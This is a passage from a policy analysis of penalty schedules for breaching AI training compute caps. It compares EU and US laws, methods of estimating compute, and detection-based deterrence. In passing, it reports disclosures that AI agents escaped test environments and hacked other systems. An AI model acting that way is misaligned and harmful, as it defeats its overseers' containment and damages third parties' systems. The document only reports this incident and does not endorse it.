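A different objection is that a low first step could make small breaches more common. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents at these centres almost doubled, and it stayed high after the fine was dropped. There was no similar rise at the four centres that never had a fine.

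Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. Or they may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and inferred from the small fine that the worst consequence was mild.

For compute caps, the objection is that a developer that has treated the cap as a prohibition might start to budget for a small breach. The gently rising fine in the example could have this effect. A developer that used twice the compute allowed would gain $291 million and face a $20 million fine, with an expected penalty of $10 million, so almost all companies would see the fine as a licence fee.

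The day-care fine was tiny, in absolute terms and compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. It was also flat, so a parent who arrived an hour late paid the same as one who arrived ten minutes late. Gneezy and Rustichini counted how many parents were late, not how late they were. Their experiment is therefore evidence about a small fine and general deterrence. It doesn't show whether a fine that rose with the delay would have brought parents back sooner.

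A graduated penalty can also start high. Suppose the fine is $600 million for any breach, plus $20 million for each additional multiple of the cap. The expected penalty for a 2x run is then $310 million, which is more than the gain. A developer with only enough chips for a run of that size would comply. A larger developer's best run is still about 22x. However, a high first step leaves less room under the ceiling for the steps above it.

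Guilt probably matters less to a large company than to a parent who sees the same teacher every day, although some of its engineers may refuse to work on a run they know is illegal. The explanation based on information applies better to companies. A company's lawyers will read the schedule, and if it lists only a modest fine, they will advise that this is the worst outcome. A law can avoid giving that impression by keeping the breach an offence, with powers to stop the run or take away the model, even where the fine is small. It is safer to do this from the start, because lateness in Haifa did not fall when the fine ended, so an authority should not count on undoing the effects of a low first step later.

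### From prisoners and parents to AI companies

An AI company plans its training runs well ahead and can choose exactly how far to exceed the cap, so it should respond more to a graduated penalty than a burglar does.

Other differences make a company's response harder to predict. The people who decide on a training run do not pay the fine. A research director might gain a great deal from a larger model and leave before the company is penalized. A compute cap might also constrain only a handful of developers. A small average effect is valuable to a police force dealing with thousands of offenders, but if four developers respond to the penalty schedule and one ignores it, that one could do most of the harm.

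Companies may also try to avoid penalties by moving or hiding their runs, which a study of penalties alone would miss. Iyengar found that offenders with two strikes became more likely to commit their crimes outside California. Whether or not that result holds up, a developer that can rent chips in another country could move its run more easily than a burglar can move to another state. A developer facing steeply rising penalties might also falsify its records, just as Marvell and Moody's robber kills a witness to avoid capture. Concealment therefore needs its own penalty, on top of the one for the overrun.

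Studies of cartel fines and emission penalties deal with companies, and they mainly help show how steeply a fine should rise. The closest test of how enforcement affects the size of violations, without the problems of crime data, is a laboratory experiment. In *Direct and Market Effects of Enforcing Emissions Trading Programs* (2006), James Murphy and John Stranlund had participants act as firms that could emit more than their permits allowed. Tougher enforcement led participants to choose smaller violations, as the theory predicts, but it also raised the price of permits, which cancelled part of the effect. A laboratory can isolate the incentive, but the stakes are small and no participant risks losing a company.

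Nobody has tested graduated penalties on AI developers, and no authority has enforced a cap on training compute, so there are no overruns to compare. Before the penalties become law, a drafter could gather some evidence cheaply by asking people who budget training runs to choose a run size under several penalty schedules, and paying them according to their choices. This would at least show whether they notice how steeply a fine rises or only its maximum, but not what they would do if they believed a rival was about to overtake them.

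## Reading AI laws and bills for penalties that rise with the breach

Nobody has enforced a compute cap, but several legislatures have written penalties for companies that train very large models, and anyone drafting penalties for a cap will probably start from one of those clauses. The European Union and three American states have enacted such laws. None of these laws caps training computation or sets a maximum penalty that rises with the computation used. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 tied its maximum penalty to computation, but at rates too low to have much effect on how much computation a developer would use.

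### Four questions for a penalty clause

A clause with a large maximum penalty may not be a strong deterrent, and one that uses words such as "severity" may not be graduated. Four questions help to establish what a clause would mean for a developer choosing the size of a training run.

1. What counts as the breach? A clause that punishes a missing report does not punish the training run that the report should have described.
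2. What counts as one violation? A maximum of $1 million per violation could mean $1 million for a whole run or $1 million for each day of it.
3. What is the maximum? It may be a fixed sum, or it may depend on something such as the company's turnover.
4. Does the maximum rise with the computation used? If it doesn't, do the criteria for setting the fine mention computation?

The legal texts show what penalties the enacted laws set. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act sets the fines for developers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *Article 101* gives its wording as of July 2026. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it. New York rewrote its RAISE Act through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which the governor signed in March 2026, according to BillSponsor's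 *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The newest law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), notes that it is the first of the three state laws to require an annual independent audit.

The table also covers three bills: California's vetoed SB 1047, the 2025 US Senate bill S. 2938, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026.

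| Law or bill | Breach | One violation | Maximum | Rises with computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Failing a duty or obstructing the Commission | Not defined | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | No |
| California SB 53 | Failing to publish or report, making a false statement, or departing from the developer's own safety framework | Not defined | $1m per violation | No |
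| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Not defined | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | No |
| Illinois act | As in California, or missing the annual audit | Not defined | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Failing a safety duty | First and later violations differ | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Yes |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Failing the bill's duties, or deploying a system while failing them | Each day counts | None stated; the minimum is $1m a day | No |
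| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Attempting to violate or get around a pause or ban | Not stated in the sponsors' summary | Dissolution for companies, 20 years in prison for individuals | Not according to the summary |

### Duties rather than caps

All four enacted laws use trigger thresholds, so a company breaches them by failing to meet its duties, not by training above the threshold. Under the AI Act, a company that trains at 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the trigger threshold, owes no fine if it meets its duties, while a company barely past 10^25 that neglects them risks the maximum fine. The European Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

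Article 101 lists four kinds of intentional or negligent breach: infringing the Act's own rules, withholding information from the Commission or falsifying it, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing the Commission access to a model for evaluation. The same maximum fine applies to all four. A developer that already expects the maximum for an infringement therefore has little to lose by misleading the Commission about it, unless the Commission fines the two breaches separately.

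The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as a company that trains such a model and has over $500 million in annual revenue. Their main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A company that has raised enough money to train past 10^26 operations but has little revenue still has some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but faces no fine under those clauses. The same revenue threshold would leave a serious gap in a compute cap, because a new company can spend heavily on training before it sells anything.

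The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. By that reasoning, the lack of a cap is a strength of these laws. The need to keep lowering a cap as algorithms improve supports this view. But transparency rules let developers choose the size of a training run, so their penalty clauses were never meant to limit it.

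Two provisions come closer to restricting training. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer will have to file a disclosure statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts before it may develop a frontier model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid contribution to the cost of running the scheme. The daily penalties for a full year would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the estimated computing cost of a current frontier run. The daily rate is the same for a run of 10^26 FLOP as for one ten times as large, and a developer that has filed can train at either size.

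The other provision requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If a developer wrote a compute limit into its framework, exceeding the limit would be a violation in all three states. Such a voluntary limit is the closest thing to a compute cap in the enacted laws. The maximum fine for a first violation would be $1 million, no matter how far the developer exceeded the limit. The developer could also raise the limit before starting the run, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

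### What would happen if a drafter copied these maximums

State legislators chose these maximums for paperwork and reporting duties, so it would be unfair to criticise the amounts for failing to deter illegal training runs. In the running example, a flat fine has to reach about $2.43 billion to deter the developer. If a compute cap used the state maximums, the attorney general would have to prove more than 800 separate violations at New York's rates, or more than 2,400 at California's, to reach that amount.

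Amendments to SB 53 reduced its maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In New York, the 2026 amendment cut the maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of large frontier developer with the one based on revenue.

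The drafter of a compute cap should expect similar pressure, and a cut of this kind especially weakens a graduated penalty. If legislators reduce every figure in a schedule by 90%, the differences between the steps also shrink by 90%. In the example, a fine of $20 million for each additional multiple of the cap brings the best run down from 43x to about 22x. With a fine of $2 million, the best run would be about 39x. If the total has to come down, it is better to lower the first step and keep the differences above it, although a low first step makes small breaches more attractive.

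New York and Illinois do have one kind of graduated penalty, in which the maximum triples after the first violation. This makes sense for missed reports, where repetition suggests that the developer isn't trying to comply. It works badly for a compute cap if each training run counts as one violation. A developer that wants to use 20 times the cap in total would face a maximum penalty of $1 million for one run at 20 times the cap, but $28 million for ten runs at twice the cap, even though the single large run is probably more dangerous.

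The law could avoid this by treating each 10^25 FLOP beyond the example's cap as a separate violation. Even with a fixed maximum per violation, the maximum total penalty would then rise with the overrun. The drafter could keep the familiar wording of the state laws and change only what counts as a violation.

The EU's maximum is far higher for large companies, because 3% of their turnover can be billions. A developer would need turnover of about $81 billion for its maximum to reach the $2.43 billion in the example. Below €500 million in turnover, the fixed alternative of €15 million applies. A company with billions from investors and almost no sales therefore has a ceiling of €15 million, which is unlikely to affect its plans. The calculation uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so the ceiling lags behind a fast-growing company's current turnover.

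Tying the maximum penalty to turnover makes it rise with the size of the company. This helps general deterrence, since large companies often have more to gain from a breach. But it does nothing for marginal deterrence, because a given company faces the same maximum whether it trains at 1.1 times a cap or 100 times.

### The maximum and the likely fine

An authority can impose less than the maximum, so a fixed ceiling still allows graduated penalties in practice. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and any commitments the developer has made. In the three states, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. If the same wording applied to a compute cap, an authority could choose to fine a 100x run far more than a 1.1x run.

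However, a developer decides how far to exceed the cap based on the fine it expects when it plans the run. Suppose the maximum fine is $1 billion and the authority intends to charge $20 million for each additional multiple of the cap. A developer that knew this would stop at about 22x the cap. A developer that expected the maximum for any breach would treat the clause as a flat fine and go to 43x. One that thought the two approaches equally likely would stop at about 29x. The authority's policy is the same in all three cases, but it has its full benefit only if the developer knows about it.

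A law may reasonably leave the amount of a fine open, because a schedule cannot anticipate everything that makes one breach worse than another, such as whether the overrun was deliberate. A company also finds it harder to treat a fine as a price if it cannot calculate the amount in advance, so uncertainty may discourage a cautious company from breaching the cap at all. But if a company expects the largest fine whatever the size of its run, the fine gives it no reason to prefer a smaller breach. Uncertainty therefore does little to limit the size of an overrun once a company has decided to exceed the cap.

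The usual criteria also fit a compute cap poorly. For most other fines under the AI Act, authorities consider a longer list of criteria, set out in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, which includes the number of people affected, the damage to them and any earlier fines. But when inspectors discover an illegal training run, the model may not have harmed anyone yet. An authority that judged gravity by damage would then treat a run at 1.1 times the cap the same as one at 100 times the cap. A drafter who wants to keep discretion should therefore name the size of the overrun as a criterion and say how much weight it carries.

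Appeals add to the uncertainty in Europe. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This is a sensible protection against mistaken or excessive fines, but it means that even the Commission cannot promise in advance what a given breach will cost.

Developers have almost no past decisions to guide them, and no authority appears to have fined a developer under any of the four laws. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois framework and audit duties begin a year after that. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies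 had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A decision in either case could show how the Commission judges the gravity of a breach, but probably not how it would treat the amount of computation used in training.

### California's computing-cost formula

SB 1047 is the clearest example of a penalty for AI developers whose maximum rises with computation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill tied penalties to the cost of computing, with a maximum of 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The bill penalized failures of duty, such as missing an annual audit or the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, but the same formula could set penalties for exceeding a compute cap.

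At the running example's assumed price of $10 million per 10^25 FLOP, a 2x run costs $20 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $2 million. A 100x run costs $1 billion, so its maximum would be $100 million. The larger run's maximum is 50 times as high, which easily passes the fourth question.

Even so, it would barely change the developer's choice. A fine of 10% of computing cost, imposed half the time, affects the size of the run as much as a 5% increase in the price of computation. If the authority always imposed the maximum, the developer's best run would fall from 43x to about 41x, or to about 38x at the 30% rate. The penalty would have to be twice the computing cost to bring the best run down to 22x, as the fine of $20 million per multiple does.

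| Fine as a share of computing cost | Fine for a 2x run | Fine for a 100x run | Developer's best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2m | $100m | 41x |
| 30% | $6m | $300m | 38x |
| 100% | $20m | $1,000m | 29x |
| 200% | $40m | $2,000m | 22x |

These figures follow from the example's assumptions, including a 50% chance of detection. None of the fines in the table would deter the developer from exceeding the cap. For a 2x run, even the 200% fine has an expected cost of only $20 million, while the run is worth $291 million to the developer after computing costs.

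The formula is practical because the authority can estimate computing cost without knowing how much the model is worth to the developer. But the penalty falls as hardware improves, which a fine per FLOP would avoid. If a dollar buys 37% more computation each year, as in the estimate that Hao and Merrill use, the formula's penalty for a run of a given size falls by about 27% a year.

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53, which replaced it. For a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $500 million at the assumed price, the maximum under SB 1047 would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million for either.

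### Daily fines in bills before Congress

Several federal bills count violations by the day. Under S. 2938, a developer would pay at least $1 million for each day of a violation, and the penalty clause states no maximum, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would set a maximum of $250,000 per violation per day. H.R. 9477, a House bill on reporting, would allow up to $2 million per violation and treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk.

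The event that triggers a daily fine matters as much as the amount. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a Senate bill that would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency access to them at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. Training the model would not trigger the fine, and a company that kept the model for internal use might never pay. A compute cap with the same wording would not penalise an illegal training run if the model stayed inside the company.

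Daily fines give a developer a reason to end a breach, but they rise with time rather than computation. With 50 times as many chips, a developer could finish a run at 100 times the cap in about as many days as a run at twice the cap, and the fine would be about the same. A developer could also lower its fine by using more chips to train faster.

### Dissolution and prison

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the closest of these bills to a compute cap, because it would prohibit development itself. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describe it in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. The ban depends on what a system can do, such as whether it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats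 Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of the agency would define "advanced" for the pause, with a threshold that could move as the technology develops. If the agency set that threshold in FLOP, the pause would work as a compute cap.

Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors introduced it. By November, with Democrats about to take control, Wilkins described the bill as gaining support.

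The summary names one penalty for companies, the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. It would apply to any company that attempted to violate or get around the pause or the ban. Dissolution is hard to adjust to the size of a breach because a company can't be partly dissolved.

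The threat of dissolution could be very effective for general deterrence. Suppose the developer in the running example is worth $100 billion. It would gain $1,213 million from a 43x run, so the threat would deter it if it saw more than about a 1.2% chance of losing the company. But the developer might not believe the threat after a small overrun. A government might hesitate to close a company with thousands of employees and millions of customers for training at 1.1 times a limit. Courts might hesitate too, as Ross suggested they do over extreme drink-driving penalties. If the government seemed willing to dissolve a company only for a very large breach, developers would face a sharp jump in the penalty at that point and almost nothing below it.

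The penalties for individuals leave more room for grading. The summary gives a maximum of 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti says the maximum would apply "in some cases", and Wilkins says it is for the worst offenders. Wilkins also reports ten-year industry bans for individual employees. Unlike a company's fine, these penalties would fall on the people who choose the size of a training run. However, neither the summary nor the two press accounts link sentence length to the amount of computation used.

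A single extreme penalty is easier to justify for the ban on superintelligence than for the pause. Sanders and Casar consider superintelligence a threat to humanity's control over its future. If they are right, any breach of the ban would be grave, and there is little reason to grade the penalty. Breaches of the pause range from a run slightly over the threshold to one far beyond it. Yet according to the summary, a company could be dissolved for breaking either prohibition. A company that had already broken the pause would therefore face no heavier penalty for going on to build superintelligence, which the bill is mainly meant to prevent. The sponsors could fix this by reserving dissolution for breaches of the ban and the largest breaches of the pause, and setting fines that rise with computation for the rest.

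## Measuring the overrun and estimating the chance of detection

An authority can impose a larger fine for a larger overrun only if it can measure the overrun. Estimates of training computation can easily distinguish a run at twice the cap from one at 100 times the cap, but they may not distinguish a compliant run from one at 1.1 times the cap. The size of a run can also affect how likely inspectors are to discover it. If they discover larger runs more often, the expected penalty rises with the overrun even under a flat fine.

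### Two ways to count the operations

Nobody counts the operations in a training run one by one. The European Commission (2025) sets out two ways to estimate the total in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which tell developers how to apply the AI Act's compute thresholds. The hardware method starts from the chips:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

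Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained an image model for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

The architecture method starts from the model and its training data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

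Training a language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or short piece of text, that the model reads. Predicting takes about two of these operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. A model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens therefore took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that their estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Language models typically achieve 20% to 60% utilisation, so an outsider who knows only the chips and the training dates could be wrong by a factor of three. The architecture method can be more precise, but it needs details that developers prefer to keep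 secret. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives about 6% more.

Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within about 18% of each. (An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean instead. The results are close, but a penalty clause would have to name one.)

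The study was about deciding which models deserve scrutiny, and it argues that mistaking 2 × 10^25 FLOP for 4 × 10^25 matters little for that purpose when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. The same error matters more for a graduated penalty. In the running example, where the assumed cap is 10^25 FLOP and the fine rises by $20 million per multiple of the cap, the fine would be $40 million too high. An authority that sets fines should therefore work from the site's own records of chip use and utilisation wherever it can, and use the architecture method as a check.

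### What belongs in the count

Disagreement about which computation to count can change the total more than measurement error does. The simplest example is post-training, which used to add little. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much computation as pre-training, but that post-training made up about 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1. If a developer with DeepSeek-R1's proportions used exactly the cap for pre-training, its total would be 1.25 times the cap, which is a breach only if the law counts post-training.

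The Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. The developer may learn from these, but they do not train the model.

Synthetic data, which AI models generate for use in training, is harder to account for. If the data is not public, the Commission counts all the computation used to generate it, so a developer that generates 100 samples and discards all but the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic data that could train any model, because it resembles an ordinary dataset and auditors would struggle to trace where it came from. They would count data that depends on the current state of the model being trained.

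That exception can cover almost all of a run's computation. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. A count that left out move generation would miss more than 99% of the computation. The Commission's broader rule suits a cap better, although inspectors would need records of data generation as well as training.

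Developers also build new models from old ones, and the Commission counts the computation used to produce any existing parameters they reuse. A cap needs the same rule, because what a model can do reflects all the computation behind it. If the law measured each run separately, two equally dangerous models could carry different penalties merely because their developers had organised the work differently. The overrun should therefore be calculated for the finished model by adding up every related run. Where several models share a base, Erben and colleagues would count the base once.

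According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but if a cap used the same rule, a model already at the limit could grow to 1.33 times the limit with nobody responsible for the overrun. The company that adds the computation should be responsible for it, however little it adds.

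### Errors close to the cap

The Commission accepts any estimation method, provided that the developer documents its assumptions and the result is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. This margin applies to the accuracy of the report and does not allow anyone to exceed a threshold by 30%. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the 30% figure dates from July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions further guidelines on general-purpose models in 2026, so a drafter should check the current text before copying the figure.

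With an error of 30%, a run reported as exactly at the cap could be anywhere from 0.7x to 1.3x the cap. To be sure of complying, a developer would have to aim for an estimate of about 0.77x the cap. If the example's assumed value formula also holds just below the cap, this caution would cost the developer about $112 million.

Measurement error matters most near the cap because it can turn a compliant developer into an offender. The schedule with a high first step sets an assumed fine of $600 million for any breach and adds $20 million for each additional multiple of the cap. If inspectors measure a 0.95x run as 1.05x, a developer that obeyed the law owes $601 million. If they measure a 10x run as 13x, the fine rises from $780 million to $840 million, an error of less than 8%.

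One remedy is a tolerance band, a range just above the cap in which the authority imposes no fine. Another is a low starting rate, so that the fine is small just above the cap and grows slowly. The table compares the two remedies, using the example's assumptions and a 50% chance of detection. The last two columns assume inspectors measure the run correctly. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Schedule | Fine if measured at 1.05x | Fine if measured at 1.35x | Developer's profit at 1.3x | Developer's profit at 2x |
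|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600m for any breach, plus $20m per additional multiple | 601 | 607 | −192 | −19 |
| The same, with no fine up to 1.3x | 0 | 607 | 111 | −19 |
| $100m per multiple beyond the cap | 5 | 35 | 96 | 241 |
| $1bn per multiple up to 1.6x, then $20m per multiple | 50 | 350 | −39 | −13 |

The tolerance band protects honest developers, but it also lets every developer exceed the cap by some margin without a fine. A run at 1.3x earns $111 million, so 1.3x becomes the real cap. The fine still jumps suddenly, now at 1.3x, and a developer at 1.25x whose run inspectors measure at 1.35x still owes $607 million. A drafter who wants a band should lower the legal cap to offset it.

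The low starting rate keeps fines small for deliberate breaches as well as for mistakes. A developer earns $241 million from a 2x run, and developers would probably come to see the fine as the price of exceeding the cap.

The schedule in the last row also starts from zero but rises quickly. Just above the cap, each additional multiple of the cap is worth about $424 million to the developer after computing costs. At a 50% chance of detection, the fine has to rise by about $850 million per multiple to cancel that gain. At $1 billion per multiple, small overruns lose money. If inspectors mistakenly measure a compliant run at 1.05x, the developer owes $50 million instead of $601 million, which is still a large fine for a measurement error. A narrow tolerance band of perhaps 5% would remove that fine, but it would also let developers exceed the cap slightly without a penalty.

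Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for tolerating small errors. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, but weapon designers could not predict a test's yield exactly. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The governments did not define "slight" in kilotons, so neither side could treat a higher figure as the new limit.

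The Threshold Test Ban Treaty did not prevent a long dispute about measurement. American officials estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests from seismic waves, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists thought the estimates were too high, because the hard rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. A new protocol then provided for on-site measurement, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

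A compute cap could copy the tolerance for rare, unintended breaches, but developers have less need of it because they can watch the count rise and end the run, while an explosion can't be stopped once it starts. MIRI points out that being able to estimate the count in advance also makes accidental breaches less likely. The seismic dispute offers drafters a more useful lesson, which is that the authority and the developers should agree on a measurement method before the first accusation and test it together on a run whose size they both know.

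### Whether inspectors notice larger runs

In the example so far, inspectors catch half of all overruns, whatever their size. Whether that assumption is realistic depends on how they look for breaches. In 1991 Steven Shavell distinguished between general enforcement, in which one monitoring effort covers many kinds of offence, and specific enforcement, in which the effort targets one kind. A police patrol is general enforcement because it may come across a vandal or a murderer, while a murder squad is specific because it investigates only murders.

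Under general enforcement, small and large offences are equally likely to be caught, so only the penalty can deter large offences more strongly. Shavell concluded that penalties should then rise with the harm and reach the maximum only for the worst acts. Under specific enforcement, the authority can set the maximum penalty for every offence and save money by searching less hard for minor ones.

*Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) describes a related argument by Mookherjee and Png (1992). If an authority sees a signal of how serious an offence is before it investigates, it can investigate the more serious cases more often. The maximum penalty applies to every offence, and marginal deterrence comes from the higher chance of investigation for more serious offences.

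A compute cap would probably need both kinds of enforcement. At a declared site, which a developer has registered with the authority, monitoring would be general, because inspectors who read every chip's records would detect a run at 2x the cap about as easily as one at 100x. A run measured at 1.1x may fall within the margin of error, so the authority may fail to prove a breach. Beyond that margin, the chance of a penalty hardly rises with the size of the overrun, so fines for breaches at declared sites have to rise with it.

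At an undeclared site, inspectors first have to find the chips. Erben and colleagues list several ways to do this, including satellite images, energy tracking, records of large chip sales and protection for whistleblowers. Most of these work better on a large site, and a larger project probably has more employees who might report it.

MIRI's contrast between 100,000 chips and 1,000 is about this kind of visibility. MIRI doubts that monitors could reliably find a cluster of 16 Nvidia H100s, but calculates that it would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI notes that a run that long would be unprecedented and might itself lead to detection. The 730-day figure matches 16 chips running without a break at their full speed of about 10^15 operations a second each. At 40% utilisation, the run would take five years. The cap in the running example is ten times higher, at 10^25 FLOP, so nobody could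 exceed it in a reasonable time with a cluster that small.

An authority can also use scaling laws to estimate roughly how much computation a finished model needed to reach its performance. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared computation. A 100x run should stand out more than a 1.1x run. But better algorithms can produce the same discrepancy, and the evidence is available only after training.

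### A flat fine with rising detection

Suppose now that the chance of detection depends on the size of the run, and write it as p(m). Under a flat fine F, the developer stops where

V′(m) − C′(m) = p′(m) × F

When detection rises with size, the right-hand side is positive, and a larger flat fine leads to a smaller run.

The table adds assumed detection rates to the running example and sets a flat fine of $1.5 billion. It also shows how many H100s a developer would need to finish each run in 100 days at 40% utilisation, which gives a sense of how visible the run would be. Dollar amounts are in millions.

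| Size of run | H100s needed | Assumed chance of detection | Expected penalty | Profit | Profit if detection is always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 3,200 | 20% | 300 | −260 | −710 |
| 2x | 5,800 | 30% | 450 | −159 | −459 |
| 10x | 29,000 | 60% | 900 | 10 | 160 |
| 43x | 124,000 | 90% | 1,350 | −137 | 463 |
| 100x | 289,000 | 90% | 1,350 | −340 | 260 |

If the chance of detection is 50% for every run, the developer would choose the 43x run and expect to earn $463 million. If the chance rises with the size of the run, only the 10x run is profitable among the sizes listed, and only by about $10 million. A flat fine can therefore work as a graduated penalty when larger runs are more likely to be detected.

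The most profitable run can fall between the sizes in the table. If the chance of detection rises by equal amounts for equal percentage increases in size between 10x and 43x, the most profitable run is about 13x, with a profit of about $13 million. Under the same assumptions, it would be about 23x with a fine of $1 billion and about 37x with a fine of $300 million. A flat fine just over $1.52 billion would deter every overrun, compared with about $2.43 billion when the chance of detection is always 50%.

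These results depend heavily on detection rates that nobody has measured. If the chance of detecting a 10x run were 55% instead of 60%, the developer would make a profit of $85 million, and at 65% it would lose $65 million. An authority could easily be wrong by much more than five percentage points, especially before it has caught anyone.

The rising chance of detection also stops deterring larger runs once inspectors catch nearly all of them. In the table, the expected penalty is the same at 43x and 100x, and only the cost of computation makes the larger run less attractive. A developer that valued each tenfold increase in computation at $10 billion would still choose a run of 434x, as it would with no fine. Better inspection that raised the chance of detection from 90% to 100% would add only $150 million to the expected penalty, so the fine itself has to rise for larger runs.

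Visibility may also depend on the size of the site and have little to do with the size of the run. A company that lawfully uses 124,000 chips to serve its customers has a very visible site whether or not it trains anything there. Satellite images would not distinguish a 2x training run from a 43x one. Inspectors would need the site's records, so enforcement would again be general, with nearly the same chance of detecting either run.

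Developers must also believe that larger overruns are more likely to be detected. They can read the fine in the law, but have to guess how likely the authority is to catch them. If a developer thinks it can hide a large overrun as well as a small one, a flat fine gives it no reason to expect a greater penalty for the large one, even if it is wrong about detection. The authority could publish the results of exercises in which inspectors search for test sites of different sizes, but this would help only if the results showed that inspectors find large sites more often.

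### When several developers breach at once

The calculation also assumes that the authority can follow up every case. Bond and Hagerty point out that tax offices, regulators and police forces cannot quickly hire more investigators, so an increase in offending lowers each offender's chance of being caught. In their basic model, two people each choose no crime, a moderate crime or a severe one. The authority sees an imprecise signal of what each has done and can investigate only one of them, so it chooses the one with the stronger signal.

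This can produce two stable outcomes with the same penalties. If one person obeys the law, the other would stand out by breaking it, and so has good reason to obey too. If both commit severe crimes, each has only a 50% chance of being investigated, which may be low enough to make the crime worthwhile. Bond and Hagerty call the second outcome a crime wave. Some reduction in the penalty for moderate crime always does more good than harm during a crime wave, because it draws people away from severe crime, but the same reduction often does more harm than good when people mostly obey the law, because it tempts them into moderate crime.

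A version of the running example shows both effects. Two developers each choose whether to stay at the cap, train at 10x or train at 43x. The fine for either breach is $2 billion, and inspectors can investigate only one developer. If one developer is at the cap, inspectors are assumed to pick the other 65% of the time when it trains at 43x and 62% of the time when it trains at 10x. If one trains at 10x and the other at 43x, they are assumed to pick the one at 43x 55% of the time.

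If one developer complies, the other would lose $87 million at 43x and $330 million at 10x, so it complies too. But if both are at 43x, each has a 50% chance of investigation and expects to earn $213 million. A developer that moved to 10x would earn only $10 million, so neither would gain by doing so.

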